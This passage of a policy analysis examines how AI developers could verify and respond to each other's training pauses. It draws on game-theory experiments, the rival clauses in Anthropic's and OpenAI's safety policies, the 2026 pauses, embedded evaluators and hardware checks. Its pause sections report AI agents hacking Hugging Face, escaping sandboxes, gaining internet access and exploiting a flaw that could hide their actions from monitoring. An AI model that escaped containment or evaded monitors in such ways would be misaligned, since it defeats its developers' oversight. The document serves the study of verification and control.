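| Cooperation | 48.2% | 49.4% | 37.5% |
| Group's gain from cooperation per round, after costs (maximum 12) | 5.78 | 5.69 | 4.01 |

Although the fees were small, paying to see records did not recoup them because it did not noticeably raise cooperation. Groups that relied on paid reports cooperated significantly less than groups with no monitoring.

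When someone pays to report a partner's behavior, somebody else gets the benefit. Kamei and Nesterov, in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found that most people reported their partner's move when it was free, and cooperation was high. A fee strongly discouraged reporting, and cooperation fell when each report reached only the partner's next partner. Two developers watching each other don't have this problem, since each uses the information it pays for. If many developers joined a pause, they could avoid it by sharing the cost of monitoring or making reports compulsory.

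### Punishment that relied on false records

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested how much harm a few false alarms do when players can punish each other. In Sydney, 339 students played 50 rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid each member 10 tokens. In half of the groups, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. The record always showed real failures to contribute, so there were false alarms but no missed violations. A false record affected earnings only if someone acted on it.

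Some groups could not punish. With regular punishment, each token spent took 3 tokens from the target, up to what the target had earned that round. With strong punishment, each token spent took 6, with no such limit. Earnings in the table are what players had left after subtracting what they spent on punishing others and what they lost when others punished them.

| Average per player per round | No punishment | Regular | Strong |
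|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
| Contribution, 10% false alarms | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Net earnings, accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Net earnings, 10% false alarms | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |
| Earnings lost to false alarms | 0.78 | 4.56 | 1.97 |

When records were accurate, groups with stronger punishment earned more. When there were false alarms, groups with regular punishment contributed more than twice as much as groups with none but earned less. The evidence for this difference in earnings is mixed, since it is significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of groups (p = 0.319). Groups with strong punishment earned about as much as those with none.

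When records are accurate, punishment can become a threat that nobody has to carry out. Groups that began and ended with full cooperation never punished anyone. When records contain false alarms, three players who always contribute will still see at least one bad record in 27% of rounds. Under regular punishment, players spent an average of 2.2 tokens punishing each bad record, which destroyed about 9 tokens in total. A contribution creates 10 tokens for the group, so punishing a contributor by mistake cancelled almost all of that benefit. Under strong punishment, each mistake destroyed about 12 tokens.

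Most of the waste was indirect. Going by the reported averages, only about 7% of regular punishment fell on contributors with false records. More was lost because players failed to contribute in 52% of cases when records could be wrong, compared with 38% when they were accurate, and because the others spent more on punishment for each record of not contributing. Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors who were punished tended to contribute less in the next round, including those whose records were wrong.

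Regular punishment was also too weak to make selfish players contribute. A player who kept the tokens gained 10 in that round and could expect to lose about 5 more to punishment than a contributor would. Strong punishment raised that expected extra loss to about 8, closer to the gain. A moderate sanction can therefore be the worst choice when records are unreliable, because it destroys a lot of earnings without deterring enough.

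Groups can also reduce the waste by deciding on punishment together. A later experiment, reported in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), found that groups cooperated more and earned more when they punished by vote than when members punished individually, whether records were accurate or inaccurate. Voting seems to have worked mainly by protecting contributors from punishment. Developers in a larger pause could require several members to agree before anyone retaliates.

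### When the punishment itself was random

A developer can know exactly what its rival did and still not know how much its own response will hurt the rival. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) isolated this problem. In its online experiment, 320 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, and everyone saw the others' contributions accurately. Each coin spent on punishment took 3 coins from the target in the control condition. In the other conditions, it took a random amount that averaged 3 but ranged from 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6.

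| | Always 3 | Random, 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who contributed at least 8 of 10 coins | 62% | 31% |
| Chance that a player punished somebody in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Coins spent on punishment per round | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Coins spent punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Net earnings per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |

Contributions tended to fall as the randomness grew, by an estimated 0.39 coins for each step in the range. But more players contributed at least 8 coins in the group with the middle range (43%) than in the group with the narrowest (35%). By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the loss in earnings came from the extra punishment and the rest from lower contributions.

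Players were also worse at targeting punishment, even though they could see exactly who had contributed. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unexpectedly harsh penalties felt unfair and provoked spite, but their experiment was not designed to test this. They also acknowledge that earlier research found no effect of uncertain punishment on cooperation.

These players already had perfect information, so better monitoring would not have helped them. Their losses are another reason for a developer to make a small, predictable response rather than a full response at random.

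### What accuracy was worth after its cost

Ambrus and Greiner's experiment gives an upper limit on what a group should pay for accuracy. Removing the false alarms would have been worth up to 4.6 tokens per player per round with regular punishment and up to 2.0 with strong punishment. Information about a violation is worth little to players who will not act on it, and without punishment removing the false alarms would have been worth at most 0.8 tokens, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

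Groups with regular punishment could also have stopped punishing, for free. If they had then behaved like the groups that could not punish, they would have earned 22.0 tokens instead of 19.1. With perfect accuracy they would have earned 23.7, minus its price. Accuracy was therefore the better choice only if it cost less than about 1.6 tokens per player per round, well below the 4.6 it seems to be worth if leniency is ignored. With strong punishment, giving up the sanction would have lowered earnings by about 1.5 tokens, so leniency was no substitute for accuracy. These differences are between small sets of groups, and some could be due to chance, but a developer should make the same comparison. It should compare the result it expects from a better monitor, minus the price, with the best result it could get from a more tolerant rule and its current monitor.

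Accuracy was worth less overall with strong punishment than with regular punishment because strong punishment left fewer defections. Among players who already comply, harsher punishment makes accuracy worth more. If everyone in these groups had always contributed, punishment after false alarms would have destroyed about 0.9 tokens per player per round at the regular strength and 1.2 at the strong one. A developer that would respond to a confirmed violation by resuming all of its suspended work should therefore be willing to pay more to avoid false alarms than one that would resume a fifth of it.

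## What AI developers' policies say about rivals, and the pauses of 2026

The players in these experiments kept their response rules to themselves. Some AI developers have published parts of theirs, in the safety policies that describe how they will handle dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI both explain there how a rival's conduct could change their own. Neither wrote its clause for an agreed pause, but each had to decide how much evidence about a rival it would need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, and the others, including Google DeepMind and Meta, may have different rules. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

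### Anthropic's restraint depends on what it knows about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic later said it had made this commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, which gave it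 an incentive not to declare it. A pause between rivals could similarly discourage developers from reporting their own violations if those who did so faced the full penalty.

The commitments that replaced the pledge are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

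The first commitment applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the obligation lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

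The second commitment applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then reduce risk overall at least as much as those competitors do, and delay its work until it does. A third commitment is to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so costs no more. This does not necessarily require a delay.

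A lenient player keeps cooperating until it has strong evidence against its partner. The second commitment requires Anthropic to restrain itself only while it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe, so it may proceed when in doubt. Suppose it has one rival, thinks that rival is 80% likely to be safe, and treats 95% confidence as strong evidence (the policy gives no figure). It starts with no obligation. A good report from a monitor that is right 90% of the time raises its confidence to 97%, and the obligation begins. One false alarm lowers its confidence back to 80% and ends the obligation until another good report arrives. With these numbers, Anthropic would behave much like a tit-for-tat player.

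Anthropic would become more tolerant as good reports accumulated. After three of them, a single bad report would still leave its confidence in the rival's compliance above 99%. But this calculation assumes the rival's conduct never changes. A rival that behaved well for months and then decided to cheat would produce the same sequence of reports, so Anthropic would have to give recent evidence more weight than the calculation does.

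The second commitment is fragile because it requires evidence about every competitor. If there are four safe competitors, and each independently has a 10% chance of being unable to prove that it is safe at a given time, Anthropic will have the evidence it needs only 66% of the time.

What the first commitment requires depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are. If a rival a year behind resumed training, Anthropic might still have a significant lead and would have to keep delaying, but if the rival were only a month behind, Anthropic could probably stop delaying after a single convincing report. Dario Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The commitment therefore provides little tolerance for apparent violations by the rivals that matter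 most.

Verification could also create an obligation for Anthropic. If all of its rivals stopped before building a highly capable model and proved it, Anthropic would have clear evidence of its lead, and the first commitment would apply if it was about to build such a model itself. If the rivals stopped but could not prove it, Anthropic could carry on. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether a commitment applies, and that it will then rely on its own judgement.

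### OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but only after checking

OpenAI's default is the opposite. When it announced a revised version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Until that happens, OpenAI's own requirements stay in force, so doubt about a rival favours restraint.

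OpenAI also set itself four conditions. It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

This resembles the advice to investigate before retaliating. The response is also partial, since OpenAI would weaken its safeguards rather than abandon them. The rival would learn from the public acknowledgement what OpenAI was reacting to, whereas players in laboratory experiments with private monitoring often could not know what their opponents were reacting to.

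But the rule applies only when a rival releases a model. A release is much easier to observe than a training run, although OpenAI would still have to judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. The rule would not apply if a rival broke a pause by training a model in secret and kept it for its own use.

The table compares the three rules by the features that mattered in the experiments.

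| | Anthropic, when ahead | Anthropic, when rivals are safe | OpenAI, after a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Clear evidence of a lead before restraint begins | Strong evidence about every relevant rival before restraint begins | Rigorous confirmation before restraint weakens |
| Tolerance of a first bad report | None if the report makes Anthropic doubt its lead | None if the evidence is no longer strong | Yes, until OpenAI has confirmed the report |
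| Return to restraint | When the lead is clear again, with no set procedure | When the evidence is strong again, with no set procedure | Not specified in the clause |
| Who judges | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

In every case, the company that would benefit from proceeding also judges the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments and the plans that depend on them. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to move forward. Outside reviewers may publish criticism of some of Anthropic's risk reports but cannot block a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject internal recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

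The companies can also change their policies. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's August announcement that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still applying its existing capability thresholds to a new model. A rival deciding whether to cheat, or whether to trust either company, cannot be sure that the current clause about rivals will still apply when the next report of cheating arrives.

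### What the companies paused in 2026

In the pauses of 2026, both companies stopped work for reasons of their own rather than under these clauses. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that its policy leaves it free to pause in circumstances the commitments do not cover.

| | What stopped | How long | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; the largest planned training run of this kind; much work on a model called Astra | Two weeks for the first; no fixed end date for the rest | 7 and 18 August |
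| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | September; the restart on 23 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its latest model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | 30 November |

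Pretraining is the initial stage of building a model. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

OpenAI's August pause followed an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI announced a halt to internal work on Astra on 7 August. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in deployment training, apparently after it had ended. The largest planned run was still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that paused work would restart when it met the new security requirements, however long that took.

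A rival following the news would have struggled to tell what OpenAI had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported on 30 July that, in the words of chief executive Sam Altman, the attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training. It is unclear whether he meant the same halt. The summary of Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described a pause in "frontier training efforts", which could cover much more than the work OpenAI listed. These differences are a kind of observation error, because a competitor that took the broadest description literally could later have mistaken permitted training for a broken promise.

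To check the pause, a rival would have needed to know which jobs were running on which chips, and which of those jobs OpenAI counted as deployment training. Better sensors would not have been enough, because OpenAI stopped only some kinds of training and continued other work, and a company can move idle chips to other jobs. An outsider measuring a data centre's electricity use might have seen no drop, or a drop with some other cause.

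### How the September pause ended

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

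OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still in force. OpenAI had not promised any rival that it would stay paused, so the restart was not a violation. But if a competitor had stopped on the same day as OpenAI and waited for news of a restart, it would have been paused for 33 days, the last 22 of them alone. Two developers in a conditional pause would therefore need to agree to announce any restart in advance, and would need some way to detect an unannounced one.

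The incident also suggests that AI agents themselves could cause execution errors, a source of error that the laboratory games did not have. OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (the restricted environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the internet. Separately, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

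None of this shows that an agent restarted a training run that managers had stopped. But if agents can hide what they do, a developer could sincerely deny a violation that took place on its own chips. Asking the developer for an explanation would not help much, and neither would inspecting its logs if the agents could avoid leaving traces in them. Before joining a conditional pause, a developer would need to show that it can enforce a stop order against its own AI systems.

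### Anthropic's two halts

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer. The outside evaluators could have confirmed that the evaluations stopped, because their own work would have stopped. A rival had no similar outside party to confirm that the environments were suspended. An environment is a set of simulated tasks, and a company that suspends some of them can use the same chips to train on others.

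The halt came shortly after OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence that either company was responding to the other's restraint. Both had recently found that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and each may have stopped because of its own findings. In a laboratory, an experimenter could test which explanation is right by changing one player's behaviour and watching the other.

The November halt was different because no incident prompted it. Amodei said Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. The company postponed pretraining its latest model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

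A rival can easily check whether a company has released a new model to the public, but a delay in pretraining is much harder to check. Even perfect evidence that no run took place in December would not show that Anthropic had planned one. A rival would have to see Anthropic's earlier schedule to know that the company had delayed a run.

A six-week pause could also begin and end between two of Anthropic's risk reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, and a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier. Embedded evaluators could watch more continuously, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies are not giving these evaluators full employee-like access.

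### How much the pauses cost, and who benefited

The pauses of August and September do not fit the prisoner's dilemma well, because OpenAI needed to repair its own security. A company can gain from such a pause even if every competitor keeps training. OpenAI's willingness to stop for 11 days is therefore weak evidence about whether it would stop mainly to reassure a rival.

The November delay is better evidence of willingness to accept a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months. A six-week delay would give up almost half of that lead, though Anthropic could recover part of it if its researchers used the time well. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price in a day, but the rise gives no reason to think that investors expected serious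 damage. A developer willing to accept a modest loss might become unwilling if a competitor were about to overtake it.

Neither company made these pauses conditional on a rival's actions. OpenAI's work restarted when it met OpenAI's own standards, and Anthropic will decide in January based on its own progress. So neither company had to decide whether to overlook a bad report about a rival. The pauses show that a large developer can stop specified work and restart it within days, which makes small, reversible responses to a bad report more practical.

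Amodei calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down instead. His position is compatible with a limited pause on particular kinds of work, but it suggests that Anthropic would not accept an open-ended one. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several AI developers signed a letter in July stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". After the summer halts, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

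Anthropic may soon publish a more predictable rule. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to complete a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date, the same month its pretraining delay is due to end. The framework would be most useful to a rival considering a conditional pause if it stated what Anthropic would do after one unconfirmed report that the rival was still training.

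## What outside evaluators and compute checks can show about a developer

Outside evaluators and hardware checks could help produce or check reports that a rival developer is still training. In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, where an evaluator might see what managers had ordered. Researchers have also proposed ways to monitor computing hardware. These checks reveal little about intentions, but some need less cooperation from the developer, which matters when the rival is in another country.

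### The promise of employee-like access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which AI models improve. His plan's first step was to embed evaluators with employee-like access, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Earlier reviewers often depended on what a company gave them. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, its non-public evidence came from internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers and interviews with key employees. An embedded evaluator could look for evidence that the company had not offered.

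KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. Later that month, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord gives no clear instructions on how to do this, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

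In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed writing the idea into law. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei named five minimum elements for any federal AI law, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. A legal duty would matter for a pause because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it has something to hide.

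### What the companies had set up by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to six METR employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

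| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat METR's team like colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names |
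| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The other arrangements are narrower. Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and those on the lowest tier investigate a limited question and need approval to publish. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

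Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

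### What an evaluator could confirm about a pause

Neither company has asked its evaluators to verify a pause, as far as their announcements show. But the access described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) would suit that job. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models being trained, follow its decisions about how to build them, speak directly to employees and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments.

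An evaluator could find out which runs had started by reading the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips and looking at the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The logs would also show how many chip-hours each job received. Suppose a pause bans any run that uses more than 5% of a developer's chip-hours in a month. At most 19 jobs can be that large, so an evaluator could sort the jobs by size and examine the biggest ones. The evaluator would not need the model architecture that Anthropic keeps from METR, because counting chip-hours doesn't require knowing how a model works.

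A developer could try to evade the limit by splitting a banned run into several jobs of 4% each. But each job after the first would have to start from a checkpoint that an earlier job saved, so the evaluator should also trace where the larger jobs got their starting models.

An evaluator can also find out what managers told their staff. If a job restarted after an order to stop, the evaluator could read the order, see which program or person launched the job, and question the engineers. This would often let the evaluator tell an accident from a deliberate violation, which a power meter can't do. In the laboratory, players cooperated more when they could see that a partner's defection was accidental.

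These checks work only with the right access. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether METR's access includes a record of every job on every cluster. METR's assignment at OpenAI would let it check whether one large run had stopped, because new checkpoints would stop appearing, but not whether OpenAI had started a different run.

An evaluator who could read every log at the company's own data centres might still miss computing power the company had rented elsewhere under another name. Managers could also give an instruction orally to a few people who never speak to the evaluator. An AI agent that could alter the logs might hide a run from both the managers and the evaluator.

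Nobody appears to have measured how often embedded evaluators raise false alarms or miss violations. Two developers could estimate the miss rate by planting test violations. With approval from a few directors, each company would occasionally start a small, harmless job that broke the rules and see whether the evaluators noticed. If the evaluators caught all 20 of 20 planted jobs, the developers could be 95% confident that evaluators miss fewer than about 14% of violations of that kind. The test would provide weaker evidence about violations that managers had worked hard to hide.

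### Telling the rival without revealing secrets

An evaluator who knows that B has paused is useful to A only if A finds out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't make public because it is commercially sensitive. A would want that same information about B. Anthropic's solution is for evaluators to see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk.

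The same arrangement could work for a pause. The evaluator could issue a short weekly statement that it had found no run above the limit since a certain date, using wording both developers had agreed on beforehand. This would reveal much less than a report on B's models, so little would need redacting. The statement should also list the clusters the evaluator examined, because a rival might otherwise think it covers more than it does.

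The negotiations over evaluators' reports show how hard it might be to agree on more than this. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Within ten days, Anthropic announced METR's more generous terms.

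Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a forbidden run and Apollo had no access to other evidence of it, OpenAI could decline to attest to it, and Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined. A rival should treat that refusal as a bad sign, but it wouldn't know how bad.

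A single organisation that evaluated both developers could apply the same definitions to each. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, includes an option in which one auditor evaluates the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become such an auditor.

However, the companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October would have prevented evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to Clubic, Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Separate teams could still use the same definition of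 a forbidden run and the same form of statement without either seeing the other company's records.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator learns much of what a company is doing from its employees, so it will miss more violations if they are unwilling to talk. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in early October, and credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting the dismissals.

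Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

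OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in their letter, but gave no details. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but the two organizations signed a new agreement in November.

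The public record does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the researchers, the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what they did. An engineer who noticed a forbidden run would have to guess whether reporting it counted as mishandling sensitive information.

OpenAI's rules for Apollo add to this risk. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. A company could make such contact much safer by stating in writing that any employee may tell an evaluator about a suspected breach of the pause. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would help employees who do not want their managers to know what they said.

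### Checking the hardware across borders

An American developer could not count on the Chinese government to let evaluators into a Chinese competitor. Checks on hardware could provide some evidence instead, because training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

| Check | What it can detect | Measured error rates | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Registered chips that leave their declared location | None known | Chips that nobody registered |
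| Satellite images and power readings | Large undeclared sites, and activity that looks like training | None known from working data centres | Permitted work that looks the same |
| Workload records | Training on declared chips | 3.06% false alarms and 1.10% missed violations in one baseline test | Operators who disguise training |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips or cables at declared sites | None known | Consent of the host government |

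**Chip tracking.** A chip with a secret key built into it can prove its identity by signing a random message from a trusted server. The time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the message and reply take less than 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip must be less than 1,000 km away. Network congestion can only make the chip look farther away than it is, which could cause a false alarm. To make it look closer, a cheat would have to extract the key and use it in a device near the server.

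Chips missing from the register are a bigger problem. If a country has a million advanced chips and the register covers 98% of them, the other 20,000 could be enough for a forbidden training run. Mowshowitz lists a Chip Security bill among the measures against China that Amodei supports, but a law covering future sales would not help find chips that smugglers had already moved. Tracking also can't show what a chip is doing, so its main use in a pause is to establish how much computing power each side has to account for.

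**Power and satellite evidence.** Satellite images can show a new building with the cooling equipment and electrical connections of a large data centre. Companies already sell suitable images, and collecting them requires no permission. The images can reveal a site that a country failed to declare. However, many permitted facilities look the same from above, and a developer could spread chips among several ordinary-looking buildings.

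To learn more, a monitor needs detailed power readings. Even then, total power may reveal little, because a run on 10,000 chips draws only about 14 megawatts (roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling), less than 3% of the load of a 500-megawatt site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector that looks instead for the repeating pattern of power use during training, but they tested it only on simulated data, so its error rates in a real data centre are unknown.

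**Workload records.** The evidence improves if the operator lets a monitor take measurements from the chips. The error rates in the table, from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, apply to single short stretches of activity. If only one stretch in a thousand were training, about 97% of the flags would be false. But a real run would trigger flags almost continuously on the same chips, while random errors would be scattered, so an inspector could ignore isolated flags and look into persistent ones. The inspector would still have trouble with permitted jobs that the classifier repeatedly mistakes for training, and with training disguised as permitted work.

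An inspector could test for disguised training by choosing random entries from a site's records, rerunning the work on a trusted computer and comparing the results. If 2% of the entries were false, checking 200 would expose at least one false entry 98% of the time. The comparison must allow for small differences, because different chips round numbers differently and honest records would otherwise fail, but too wide a margin may let false records pass.

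To rule out a large run by accounting for chip-hours, an inspector also needs records that cover nearly all the chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a forbidden run on 10,000 chips for the same period needs 7.2 million. If the inspector can account for 95% of the total, only 3.6 million remain, which is too few for the run. But two such data centres would together leave 7.2 million unexplained, which is exactly enough. An agreement therefore has to limit the unexplained chip-hours across all of a developer's sites combined.

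**On-site inspection.** Inspectors can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, and trace the cables that join chips into a cluster. This requires no new technology, but the host government has to let them in. Broken chips and clerical mistakes can make an honest site's inventory look wrong. Inspectors can also miss a violation by coming at the wrong time. If unannounced visits come at random, 30 days apart on average, and each would expose any training run in progress, a 90-day run has a 5% chance of escaping detection and a 20-day run has a 51% chance. If visits followed a known schedule, a developer could fit every short run between them.

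### Combining the checks

Using several checks can make up for the weakness of each. Two checks that each miss 20% of violations will together miss only 4% if their failures are unrelated, but they will still miss 20% if both miss the same violations, such as runs at undeclared sites. Chip tracking, workload records and on-site inspection can all miss these runs because they start from a list of known chips or sites. Satellite searches are valuable because they don't need such a list, though they can't show what a building's chips are doing. An employee who reveals an undeclared site could be even more valuable.

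More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly reports a violation 3% of the time, an honest developer faces at least one false report in about 11% of inspection periods. One sensible approach is to use continuous measurements to decide where to inspect, and to retaliate only if inspectors find a violation or the host refuses to let them in.

### What access costs

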